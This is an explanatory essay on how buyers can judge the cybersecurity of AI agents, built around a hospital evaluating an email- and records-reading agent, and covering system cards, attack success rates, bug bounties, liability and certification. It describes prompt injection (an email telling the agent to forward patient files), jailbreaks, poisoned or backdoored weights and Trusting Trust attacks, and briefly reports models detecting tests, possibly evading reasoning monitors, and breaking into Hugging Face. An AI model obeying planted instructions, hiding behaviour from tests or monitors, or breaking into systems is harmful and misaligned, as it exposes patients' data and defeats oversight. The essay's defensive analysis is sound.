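# Trust in the cybersecurity of AI systems: how it is established, measured and lost

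## What it means to trust the security of an AI system

People trust the cybersecurity of an AI system when they rely on it to resist attack without having checked it themselves. Nearly everyone who buys, uses or regulates AI does this. They rely on evidence that someone else produced, such as the developer's account of its own testing, a certificate, an auditor's opinion, the results of staged attacks or a technical proof. A single purchase is the easiest way to see how much reliance each kind of evidence deserves.

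Suppose a hospital is considering an AI agent from an outside company. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can act as well as answer questions, for example by searching files, sending messages and filling in forms. This one would read staff email and patient records, draft referrals and chase missing test results. It would need access to nearly everything a thief would want, and it would regularly read messages written by strangers. The company says the agent is secure. The hospital has to decide whether to accept it, even though the company won't hand over the model for inspection and none of the hospital's few technicians, nor its security officer, has ever tested a language model.

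### Trust, trustworthiness and warrant

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that people plan with more information than they could gather and verify alone. It also reports substantial disagreement among philosophers about what trust is, but a narrow definition is enough for the hospital. Trust here means relying on a system's security without checking it oneself, and trustworthiness is the degree to which the system has the security people rely on.

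Public debate tends to confuse trust with trustworthiness, which the philosopher Onora O'Neill calls a major curiosity in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009). Pollsters can find out whom people trust by asking them. Finding out who is trustworthy is much harder, because untrustworthy people have to hide it. A false promise fails at once if anyone can detect it. Knowing who is trusted doesn't help to identify who is trustworthy. O'Neill's example is the marketing line that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong, when in fact they can. An AI company's sales presentation to a hospital will probably include a page of client logos, some from other hospitals, and by her argument that page is close to worthless. It shows that other clients trusted the company, but they may have been looking at the same page. In the Holberg Prize's interview *What ought we do?*, O'Neill says she wants people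 to align trust with trustworthiness and mistrust with untrustworthiness.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in a model with respect to a *contract*, meaning a stated behaviour. A person trusts the model if they believe it can keep to the contract and accept being vulnerable if it does not. The model is trustworthy if it really can keep to the contract. Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. Trust is *warranted* when trustworthiness causes it, which can be tested by changing the model's ability to keep to the contract and checking whether trust changes too. In the paper's example, well-funded companies tend to produce both polished interfaces and good models, but a user whose confidence comes from the interface would stay just as confident if somebody secretly ruined the model.

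Trust in a system's security is warranted when it rests on evidence that would have looked different had the system been insecure. Suppose the company selling the hospital its AI agent had switched off the filter that screens incoming email for planted instructions. The demonstration and the logos would have looked the same, so trust based on them is unwarranted. A week of competent attempts to attack the agent through its inbox would probably have come out differently. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that trust can be appropriate without being warranted, as when a hospital buys an agent because of the logos and it happens to be secure.

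Jacovi and colleagues wrote about an individual user, though they think parts of their account also apply to organisations. They allow two sources of warranted trust: understanding how the model reasons, which the hospital cannot do, and observing how it behaves. Trust based on observed behaviour is really trust in the evaluation scheme, and that trust is warranted only if a model that cannot keep the contract also cannot pass. For most contracts, this depends on whether the test cases resemble the cases that turn up later. That is harder to ensure in security, where an attacker chooses the later cases and has every reason to choose ones the testers never thought of.

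### What a security claim has to state

Jacovi and colleagues insist that the contract be explicit. "Our agent is secure" fails on that count, since no event would clearly break it. If a patient's record leaks, the company can reply that the thief used a stolen password, or that the hospital was running an old version, or that nobody could have stopped an attacker of that calibre. A security claim that a buyer can hold someone to names the system, the property it keeps, the attacker, the attack budget (the number of attempts, computing power, time and access that the attacker has) and the period. The company's sentence might then become:

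> When release 4.2 of the agent can read staff email and patient records and send replies, it will not disclose a patient's record to an outsider who can email staff but has no hospital account. This holds even if the outsider makes 1,000 attempts over 30 days and revises each one based on the last. The claim is valid until 31 March 2027 or until the company changes the underlying model, whichever comes first.

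The figures are invented, but each part of the sentence narrows the claim. A test of release 4.2 is no evidence about release 4.3, an agent that never discloses a record might still delete one, and a nurse with a login is a different kind of attacker from a stranger with an email address.

The budget is the easiest part to overlook, and Ross Anderson explained why it matters in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He imagined a large product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find, on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds about 10,000, but has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug, because different testers find different bugs. (Anderson gives these figures as 100,000 and 10%, but his own inputs produce the lower ones, which strengthen his argument.)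 The attacker needs only one bug. Anderson suggested solutions, such as making the security-critical part of a system small enough for testers to find every bug in it, but he doubted that platform vendors would choose this, because it makes work harder for the application developers they want to attract.

An attacker can get at the hospital's records in several ways. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the agent reads, to turn the agent against its user or operator. For example, an email that looks like a referral might contain an instruction to forward the last ten patient files. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and finds an input that gets the model to do what its developer has forbidden. In data poisoning, someone slips doctored examples into the model's training data so that it misbehaves later, perhaps only when a particular phrase appears.

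Other attacks target the things around the model. A thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, can practise attacks on a private copy indefinitely without being watched. An attacker can also compromise a supplier whose software the company builds on. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025) warns of tampered versions of popular open models spreading through sites such as Hugging Face, which hosts thousands of models maintained by volunteers. Attackers can also break in by ordinary means, such as a guessed password or an unpatched server, which requires no knowledge of AI.

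Testers can use static attacks, which they prepare in advance and don't change in response to the defence, or adaptive attacks, which they revise based on how the defence works or responds. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test scenarios, or of attempts, in which the attack succeeds. Anyone who quotes an ASR has to say whether it counts scenarios or attempts.

### Why a learned model is harder to vouch for

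Anderson's million bugs were in conventional software, which is also hard to secure. But a login screen has an exact specification: admit the user if and only if the password matches. A tester can therefore tell whether any result is right. Nobody can write an equally exact specification for "act on the doctor's instructions and ignore instructions that arrive inside a patient's email", partly because patients make legitimate requests by email. Developers instead train the model on examples until its choices about which instructions to follow mostly match their own, and the distinction it has learned is recorded only in its weights.

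Buyers cannot rely on inspection to find a back door in a model. *Beyond Trusting Trust* compares a model with a compiled program that hides a back door. A careful analyst can take the program apart and find the comparison and jump instructions that activate the back door, because people can trace the logic of machine instructions. However, tampered weights contain no such instructions. The paper gives the example of a coding model that writes exploitable code only when a particular copyright header is present, so tests without that header do not reveal the tampering.

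Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, note that even a flawless evaluation before release captures only one moment, while inputs and patterns of use keep changing. They add that evaluators mostly test the model alone, whereas the hospital uses it with particular access rights, safeguards and staff habits. They also report that the most capable models can increasingly detect a test and behave differently during it, in which case a good result may understate the risk.

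Chance also affects whether an attack works. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software around it usually draws one at random, so the same email can produce different behaviour each time. An attack that fails once may work on the fortieth try with identical wording. A single test in which the attack fails is therefore weak evidence of security, and a security claim that omits the number of attempts is of little use for judging an agent that strangers can email repeatedly.

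### Why the market does not do the sorting

The hospital may still have to judge a product's security itself, because the market does not always drive out insecure products. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how this can happen, and Anderson retells the argument with round numbers. A town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which, but buyers do not. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so buyers notice that they are getting only bad cars, and the price drops to $1,000.

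In Akerlof's own, harsher version, no cars are sold at all. The quality *x* of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at *x* and buyers value it at 1.5*x*, so every car ought to find a buyer. At a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* are willing to sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, which is worth 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, to a buyer. This is always less than the price, so nobody buys. Honest sellers go out of business along with dishonest ones, and Akerlof counts the honest sellers' lost trade as part of the cost of dishonesty.

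Security is a good candidate for Akerlof's model. The hospital will learn within a week whether the agent drafts decent referrals, but it may never find out how close the agent came to leaking the files. Anderson and Tyler Moore write that most users cannot tell good security from bad, so developers get no reward for strengthening their code. Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply this argument to AI. They argue that a firm that pays for safety teams and attack testing cannot charge more for the result, because a rival can advertise the same claims. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small and the paper argues for certification, but the gap between valuing these practices and being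 able to assess the risks is what one would expect from Akerlof's model.

In Akerlof's model, sellers know what they are selling. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a reply to Anderson, argues that in security the sellers are as ignorant as the buyers, and proposes a different model, which *The Market for Silver Bullets* sets out. This seems at least half right for AI. The hospital's supplier may well have built its agent on another company's model and have only a rough idea of how well the combination resists attack. The remedy depends on which account is correct. If sellers know how secure their products are, the remedy is to make them disclose it or pay when they are wrong. If they do not know, disclosure reveals little, and somebody has to produce the knowledge by testing.

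Ignorance is one cause of poor security, but Anderson's broader thesis is that security fails when the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it breaks. When a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, banks in the United States had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and epidemics of fraud followed, while American banks spent less on security and suffered much less fraud. Anderson's medical example is closer to this case. When insurers rather than hospitals pay for a medical payment system, it fails to protect patients' privacy wherever privacy conflicts with the insurer's wish for data. If the agent leaks data, the patients are harmed first, and the contract determines how much of the harm reaches the company.

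Akerlof lists institutions that arise to counter such markets: guarantees, which move the risk to the seller; brand names, which disappointed customers can punish; and licensing and other certification. But the certifier has to be credible. Under the Orange Book, an early American scheme for evaluating computer security, the government evaluated products that it planned to use itself. A later European scheme had the vendor pay for the evaluation, and the international Common Criteria kept this arrangement. Vendors could then shop around for the most lenient evaluator. Anderson had been involved in about six disputed cases under the Common Criteria and found the approach unsatisfactory in all of them.

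### Where checking stops

Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), makes the classic argument for why even a hospital with unlimited money could not escape the need to trust others by checking everything itself. A compiler is the program that turns source code, which people can read, into the machine code that a computer runs. Thompson altered a compiler so that it added a secret way in whenever it compiled the login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice this, so he also made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a compiler. He could then delete every trace from the source. Inspectors would find the source clean, but recompiling it with their existing compiler would produce another compromised compiler.

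*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson used this attack on another group at Bell Labs, who never found out, and that he had also rigged the disassembler they might have used to examine the machine code. Thompson concluded that no scrutiny of source code protects anyone from code they did not entirely write themselves, and that the lower the level of the tampering, the harder it is to detect. A line under the lecture's title suggests that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software.

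Wheeler's paper describes a partial defense. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler bit for bit. A difference points to tampering. The method works as long as the second compiler does not carry the same attack. That assumption remains unchecked, but an attacker would now have to corrupt both compilers.

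Later work has extended the problem beyond compilers. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) spreads the attack through a complete operating system using *strip*, a utility that trims finished programs. *ImpNet* (2022) describes a compiler that adds a back door to a neural network while preparing it for deployment, and reports that no defence known at the time was sufficient to detect it. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) tests the idea on three coding agents that write their own successors. Some of the attacks were viable, but not all, and the paper raises the concern that the root of trust in such systems will often not be a human.

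The hospital relies on an auditor, who relies on the company's logs, which depend on a cloud provider's software running on chips that nobody in the chain has looked inside. Checking has to stop somewhere, but the hospital has some choice over where it stops and whom it relies on at that point. Jacovi and colleagues accept that an expert's judgement can give non-experts grounds for trusting a model, and add that what makes an expert trustworthy is a question about trust between people.

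### What the hospital could ask for

The burden of proof should lie with the company, in the view of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) holds that those who release AI systems should have to show that the systems perform as claimed, and should go on showing it throughout the systems' life. O'Neill adds a condition that a good deal of paperwork fails: the people who have to decide must be able to use the evidence. Hospitals know the problem from their own consent forms, which patients sign without understanding. With that in mind, and asking of each item whether it would look any different if the agent were insecure, the security officer could request:

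- the company's own account of its testing, including the system card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model before release;
- a certificate, in which an independent body states that the system met criteria set beforehand, or an attestation report, an auditor's signed opinion on the company's controls;
- an independent audit of the developer of the underlying model, by people with access to its systems and staff;
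- the results of red-teaming, meaning authorised attempts to break the system in order to find its weaknesses, with the attacker and the budget stated and a note of whether the attacks were adaptive;
- technical guarantees, such as a mathematical proof about the model, a design that leaves the agent unable to send records out whatever it reads, or remote attestation, a cryptographic proof, made by hardware, of which software a distant computer is running;
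- a record of past incidents, with the dates on which the company discovered each one and told its customers;
- a guarantee in Akerlof's sense, under which the company pays if the claim turns out to be false.

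## What developers say about their own security

The company selling the hospital its agent will offer its own account of the agent's security before any other evidence, because that is the easiest evidence to produce. The company knows the agent better than anyone, but it also gains the most from overstating the agent's security. Its claims can still count as evidence if they are specific enough for an observation to contradict them, someone outside the company can make that observation, and the company loses something when its claims are contradicted.

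Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, a page for users of its chatbot, does not meet the first condition. Google writes that it "uses advanced security measures" to identify suspicious content, and that Gemini may issue a warning or leave the content out of its answer. This description gives no figure, attacker or budget, and it would still be true if attacks succeeded every day.

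OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) estimates that attacks from a set of 1,810 got the model to follow planted instructions 8.5% of the time when given 15 attempts per scenario. Anyone with the same attacks and access to the same version of the model could rerun the test, and a different result would embarrass OpenAI.

In theory, checkable claims like this could prevent the market failure that Akerlof described. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) explains how. Suppose that five suppliers know their agents' attack success rates, which are 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and that a buyer assumes the average, 15.2%, for any supplier who stays silent. The best three suppliers will publish, because their rates are below the average. The buyer now assumes 30% for the remaining two, so the supplier with 20% publishes too, and the buyer can infer that the last supplier's rate is 40%.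 This reasoning requires a common scale and buyers who know that a silent supplier is withholding a figure, but neither condition holds for AI agents.

Developers' admissions about their own security deserve more weight than their boasts, since companies rarely invent bad news about their products. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that, of the models it compared as agents, this one refused malicious requests least often. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI concedes that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning. These admissions are credible, but they aren't evidence that the favorable figures published alongside them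 are accurate.

### What the system cards report

Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, or better on every prompt-injection evaluation it reports. Its launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), makes the slightly stronger claim that the model is "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". Both claims are relative, so a buyer needs to know how Opus 5 performed to interpret them.

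The Opus 5 card, quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), reports results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems. An attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. In a separate test of web browsing, no attack succeeded across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Results like this can depend on safeguards added outside the model, such as a second program that screens what the model reads.

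In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI built. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted 96.23%. In an external evaluation with Gray Swan, 8.5% of attacks succeeded against Astra, compared with 27.0% against Sol.

Google's model card for Gemini 3 gave an improvement over earlier models but no absolute attack rate, as VentureBeat found when it compared what developers publish. Google has since announced a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, so this describes its earlier reporting. xAI uses a different test, AgentDojo, a public benchmark that plants instructions in the material an agent reads while it works. Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives an attack success rate of 0.33 on that benchmark.

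The table sets these figures side by side. A dash marks a detail missing from the passage or summary that gives the figure.

| Model | Benchmark | Attempts allowed | Kind of attack | Added safeguards | Tester | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 1 or 15 | — | — | Gray Swan benchmark, reported by Anthropic | 0.2% or 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use, 129 scenarios | — | — | — | Anthropic | 0% |
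| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect tests | Averaged per query | Generated by GPT-Red | — | OpenAI | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 curated attacks | 15 | Static | On | OpenAI with Gray Swan | 8.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | AgentDojo | — | — | — | xAI | 33% |
| Gemini 3 | — | — | — | — | Google | Relative improvement only |

### Why the figures do not form a ranking

The smallest number in the last column is not a sound basis for choosing a model, because the same model can have different scores in different developers' cards. Anthropic and OpenAI both report how GPT-5.6 Sol did on a Gray Swan benchmark with 15 attempts. Anthropic's figure is 20.0% and OpenAI's is 27.0%. OpenAI used attacks from Gray Swan competitions held up to April 2026, and it warns that its comparison figures may come from later versions of older models. Whatever its cause, this seven-point difference is larger than the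 gap between Opus 5 at 2.0% and Astra at 8.5%.

The scores of Opus 5 and Astra differ by a factor of about four, while Sol's two scores differ by a third. A reader who had to guess might therefore still favour Opus 5 on this kind of test. But nobody tested the two models on the same attacks under the same conditions, so that guess shouldn't be the basis for a purchase.

VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 were much more likely to succeed with repeated attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% on a single try and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it was 57.1% by the 200th try.

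The average success rate per attempt doesn't determine the success rate after many attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 17.8% and *k* = 200, that is almost 100%, but all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed about a fifth of the time. Some scenarios are much harder to break than others, and retrying in a hard one adds little to the chance of success. Putting the average rate into the formula therefore gives only an upper limit on the rate after many attempts, even if the attempts within each scenario are independent.

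Under that limit, Astra's average of 0.21% per query could grow to at most 3.1% over 15 independent attempts. OpenAI's external evaluation produced 8.5%, so the larger number of attempts explains less than half of the difference between Astra's two scores. The rest must come from the attacks themselves or from other differences between the tests.

Astra's failure rate was one-eighteenth of Sol's on the internal injection tests and about a third of Sol's on the Gray Swan attacks. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker using the GPT-Red approach, and then tested it with GPT-Red's evaluations. A model can learn the patterns of the attacker it trains against. In a separate test of jailbreaks, OpenAI guarded against this by generating half of the prompts with an attacker that it had kept out of training. It also warned that these prompts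 were designed to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to score badly. Some of the improvement in a fixed test like this may come from how the testers chose the attacks.

OpenAI also ran an adaptive jailbreak test, in which the attacker could respond to the model's answers over several turns. The scoring was strict, since Astra passed at a budget of *n* attempts only if it withheld unsafe help in all *n*. But OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without its production safeguards, and a jailbreak involves a hostile user, so the result is weak evidence about the risk from a stranger's email to a hospital.

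Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat notes that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment, even without added safeguards, although the same model often gave way in a graphical interface. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller Haiku 5.5 largely matched the company's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On the Gray Swan benchmark, however, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly because of graphical computer use. The ranking of models from the same company therefore depends on the test. The hospital's supplier might well choose a budget model to sort routine email, and the flagship's figures would not show how secure that model is.

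Adding safeguards can change a test result more than switching to a new model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Anthropic's results with safeguards apply to its own products, so a supplier that builds an agent on the model alone may not get the same protection. A hospital buying such an agent should ask which safeguards it runs and request test results with exactly those switched on.

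Even following one developer over time can be difficult. According to VentureBeat, in the card for GPT-5.5 OpenAI tested prompt injection only through connectors, which link the model to outside services, and only with known attacks. It scored robustness, so higher was better, whereas Anthropic counted successful attacks. OpenAI has since retired the connector test because recent models do too well on it. That's a good reason to retire a test, but buyers can no longer use it to compare new models with earlier ones.

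The hospital's risk of a breach depends on how many hostile emails arrive, how good they are and what the agent can do once it obeys one. None of these percentages measures that risk. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about Sol's 3.77% failure rate in OpenAI's indirect tests. Published rates are most useful for comparing two models in the same test. The later section on claimed and demonstrated robustness compares such figures with independent tests.

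### Promises about future conduct

A system card describes tests that have already happened. Developers also promise future actions, but nobody can check these promises when developers make them, so their value depends on what stops developers from dropping them later.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a system card, and critics thought this broke commitments it had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said that a fuller technical report would follow once the final version was available. It then published a six-page card, which at least one governance expert found "meager", Fortune later reported. The two sides could disagree because a promise to publish leaves room for argument about what counts as a release and how much detail is enough.

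Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first adopted in 2023, seemed firmer. It committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards, including those against theft of model weights, fell behind the dangers of its models. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

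Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research on the strongest models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The new policy replaces the pledge with published plans and regular disclosure. Anthropic expects to issue a risk report every three to six months that covers more than its system cards do, alongside a roadmap of its goals for safety measures.

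Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, was more worried. He told TIME he thought the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He feared that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any one moment setting off an alarm. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its account *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

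Anthropic's argument about competition may be right, but it applied just as well in 2023. The original pledge was valuable because it bound the company even when keeping it would hurt, and Anthropic removed it as that situation drew nearer. It did so openly, which is better than quietly breaking a rule that is still officially in force. For a buyer, though, a voluntary policy is evidence of what a developer intends now, but weak evidence of what it will do under pressure unless someone else can enforce the policy. Three advocacy groups made the same complaint about "relying on the good will of companies" in a proposal that NTIA quotes.

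The hospital can apply this to its own supplier. The supplier can say "We take prompt patching seriously" and change that policy next month, but the hospital can enforce a contractual promise to fix critical flaws within seven days or refund a month's fees.

### Rewards for breaking the system

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report a flaw. A developer that claims its system is secure and offers $20,000 for a working attack gives outsiders a reason to test the claim, and loses money if they show that it is false.

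Developers raised these offers during 2025. OpenAI increased its top reward for exceptional, critical security findings from $20,000 to $100,000. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past its safeguards on a range of forbidden questions. Google announced a programme for its AI products with rewards of up to $30,000, including bonuses for unusually original reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a section on a live bug bounty covering several of the settings in which the model works.

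The scope of a reward programme matters more than its headline reward. OpenAI's $100,000 reward covered flaws in its products and infrastructure, but not jailbreaks. Google offered to pay for reports of planted instructions that made an AI product take a harmful action, such as unlocking someone's door, but directed complaints about forbidden content elsewhere. A large unclaimed reward is not evidence about attacks outside the programme's scope.

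Even within the scope, an unclaimed reward is informative only if skilled people tried to claim it. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent has a serious flaw, and that a skilled team would find it 80% of the time. If a skilled team tries and fails, the chance of a flaw drops to about 17%. If there was only a 5% chance that a skilled team tried, an unclaimed reward lowers the chance of a flaw only to 49%. Developers should therefore publish the number of serious participants and the hours they spent. The reward also has to compete with what an attacker could earn by using the flaw or selling it to criminals.

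Anthropic published such figures for an early version of its constitutional classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. It offered a bounty of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one without success. This was real evidence, but about a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 the company opened a more usable version to the public. Of the 339 people who took part, four passed all eight levels within a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. The prototype's results had therefore given buyers little information about the version they were more likely to use.

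### Liability for false claims

Few developers promise to pay if their claims are false, but the law can make them pay. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. It brought a case against IntelliVision, a California maker of face-recognition software, over a security claim almost as simple as "our agent is secure".

IntelliVision said its anti-spoofing technology ensured that nobody could trick its face-recognition system with a photograph or a video. The claim named a specific property and implied a fairly clear attacker, such as a thief who holds up a picture of the homeowner to a face-recognition lock. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this claim. The complaint also covered claims that the software was free of racial and gender bias.

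Under the FTC's long-standing rule on advertising, a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim when it makes the claim, and making one without that basis is itself deceptive. The FTC therefore did not have to show that photographs fooled the system. The rule is close to the idea of warranted trust, because a company that never tested its claim cannot defend itself by showing that the claim happens to be true.

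IntelliVision settled, and the order barred it from misrepresenting how well its software detects spoofing and required it to back any future claim of that kind with competent and reliable testing. It paid no fine, but each violation of the order could cost it tens of thousands of dollars. That would be a small sum for a large AI developer, and the bad publicity would probably do more harm.

Because this kind of liability penalizes specific claims that turn out to lack support, a cautious legal department will prefer vague ones. The FTC was able to test "cannot be tricked by a photograph" against the company's files, but "uses advanced security measures" would have given it almost nothing to test. Buyers have to counter this by disregarding vague statements and writing specific ones into the contract. The hospital could copy the claim about release 4.2 into its agreement and state what the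 supplier owes if the claim proves false.

The FTC has since begun investigating the largest developers. On 30 September 2026 an official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). As of early October it seems to have produced no public complaint, settlement or findings, so it gives the hospital no reason yet to believe or disbelieve any particular developer.

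## How security certificates for AI are issued and what they cover

The company selling the agent can also send the hospital documents issued by outside assessors. These will probably include an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report, and perhaps something newer with "AI" in the title. For each document, an assessor compared some part of the company's work with a list of written criteria. That part usually wasn't the agent, so the hospital needs to know what each assessment covered.

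Buyers seem to find such documents reassuring. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which sells certification, cites research in which 67% of business leaders would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. The finding concerns trust rather than trustworthiness, so it gives a company good reason to buy a certificate but gives the hospital no evidence about the company's security.

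### One certificate from start to finish

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. Experts from national standards bodies write it in committees run by ISO and IEC, two international organisations that do not certify anyone themselves. A company that follows the standard has to identify its security risks, choose measures, called controls, to reduce them, check that the controls work and correct the ones that don't. An example of a control is a rule that people who leave the company lose their accounts the same day.

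The company decides what the certificate will cover. If the scope is "software development at the Leeds office", the certificate doesn't cover a support team in another city that can open customers' records, or the internal security of the developer whose model the company rents. The company then goes through the standard's 93 reference controls and records which ones it applies and why it omits the rest. None of them deals specifically with language models.

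Next, the company collects policies, risk assessments, access logs, training records and meeting minutes as evidence, often for several months. It audits itself and then hires a certification body. The body's auditors first read the documents to see whether the company is ready. On a later visit they interview staff and check records to find out whether people do what the documents describe.

Auditors can check only a sample of the records. Suppose 200 people left the company last year and ten of them kept working accounts by mistake. An auditor who draws 25 of the 200 names at random has about a 25% chance of picking none of the ten, and would then conclude that the control works. If the auditor finds one, the company must correct the failure, and if the failure is serious, it must do so before it can get the certificate. Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit decides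 whether to issue the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year and a full audit before renewal.

Most certification bodies are private firms. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that each EU country has a single accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that assesses and monitors these firms. (All four authors work for the German accreditation body.) The company seeking the certificate pays the assessor. The paper reports that scholars have criticised the EU's AI law for relying on private bodies under contract to the providers they assess. Anderson made a similar complaint about the Common Criteria. The risk of losing accreditation gives assessors a reason to be careful, but the accreditor also sees only a sample of their work.

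A certification body can also operate without accreditation. HITRUST, an American organisation that sells a competing certification, points out that both accredited and unaccredited bodies audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the equivalent standard for managing AI. The hospital should therefore look for an accreditation mark and ask the certification body to confirm that it issued the certificate. The next section covers whether certified organisations are safer, and the case of the compliance company Delve.

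### What the assessor looked at

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001. It covers how a company manages an AI system, including who is responsible for it, how the company assesses its effects and what records the company keeps. Both standards allow a company to accept a risk. If the right manager accepts the risk of prompt injection and the company documents the decision properly, an auditor can find that the company meets the standard even though its AI agent remains easy to hijack.

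Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe this as the difference between responsible AI, which concerns internal process, and trustworthy AI, which concerns results that outsiders can verify. They compare it to buying a car, where the buyer wants to know that the factory follows good practice but relies on the car itself having passed its safety tests. HITRUST similarly says that ISO/IEC 42001 does not deeply assess the security of AI systems in use. The criticism serves HITRUST's interests, but it is fair because the standard was never meant to be a security test.

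A SOC 2 report is an attestation report, though salespeople often call it a certificate. A licensed accountant signs it under rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its own system and chooses its own controls, which must meet the institute's criteria for security and for any of four optional topics the company includes, such as confidentiality. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular day, so the report can be accurate even if staff later stop following them. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the tests and any failures.

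The hospital should check what a SOC 2 report leaves out. The company may exclude a supplier, such as its cloud host or the developer of the underlying model, from the accountant's examination if the report discloses this. Most reports also list controls that the customer has to operate, which for this agent might include restricting which mailboxes it can open. If the hospital gives the agent access to every mailbox, the accountant's favourable opinion no longer applies to the hospital's situation.

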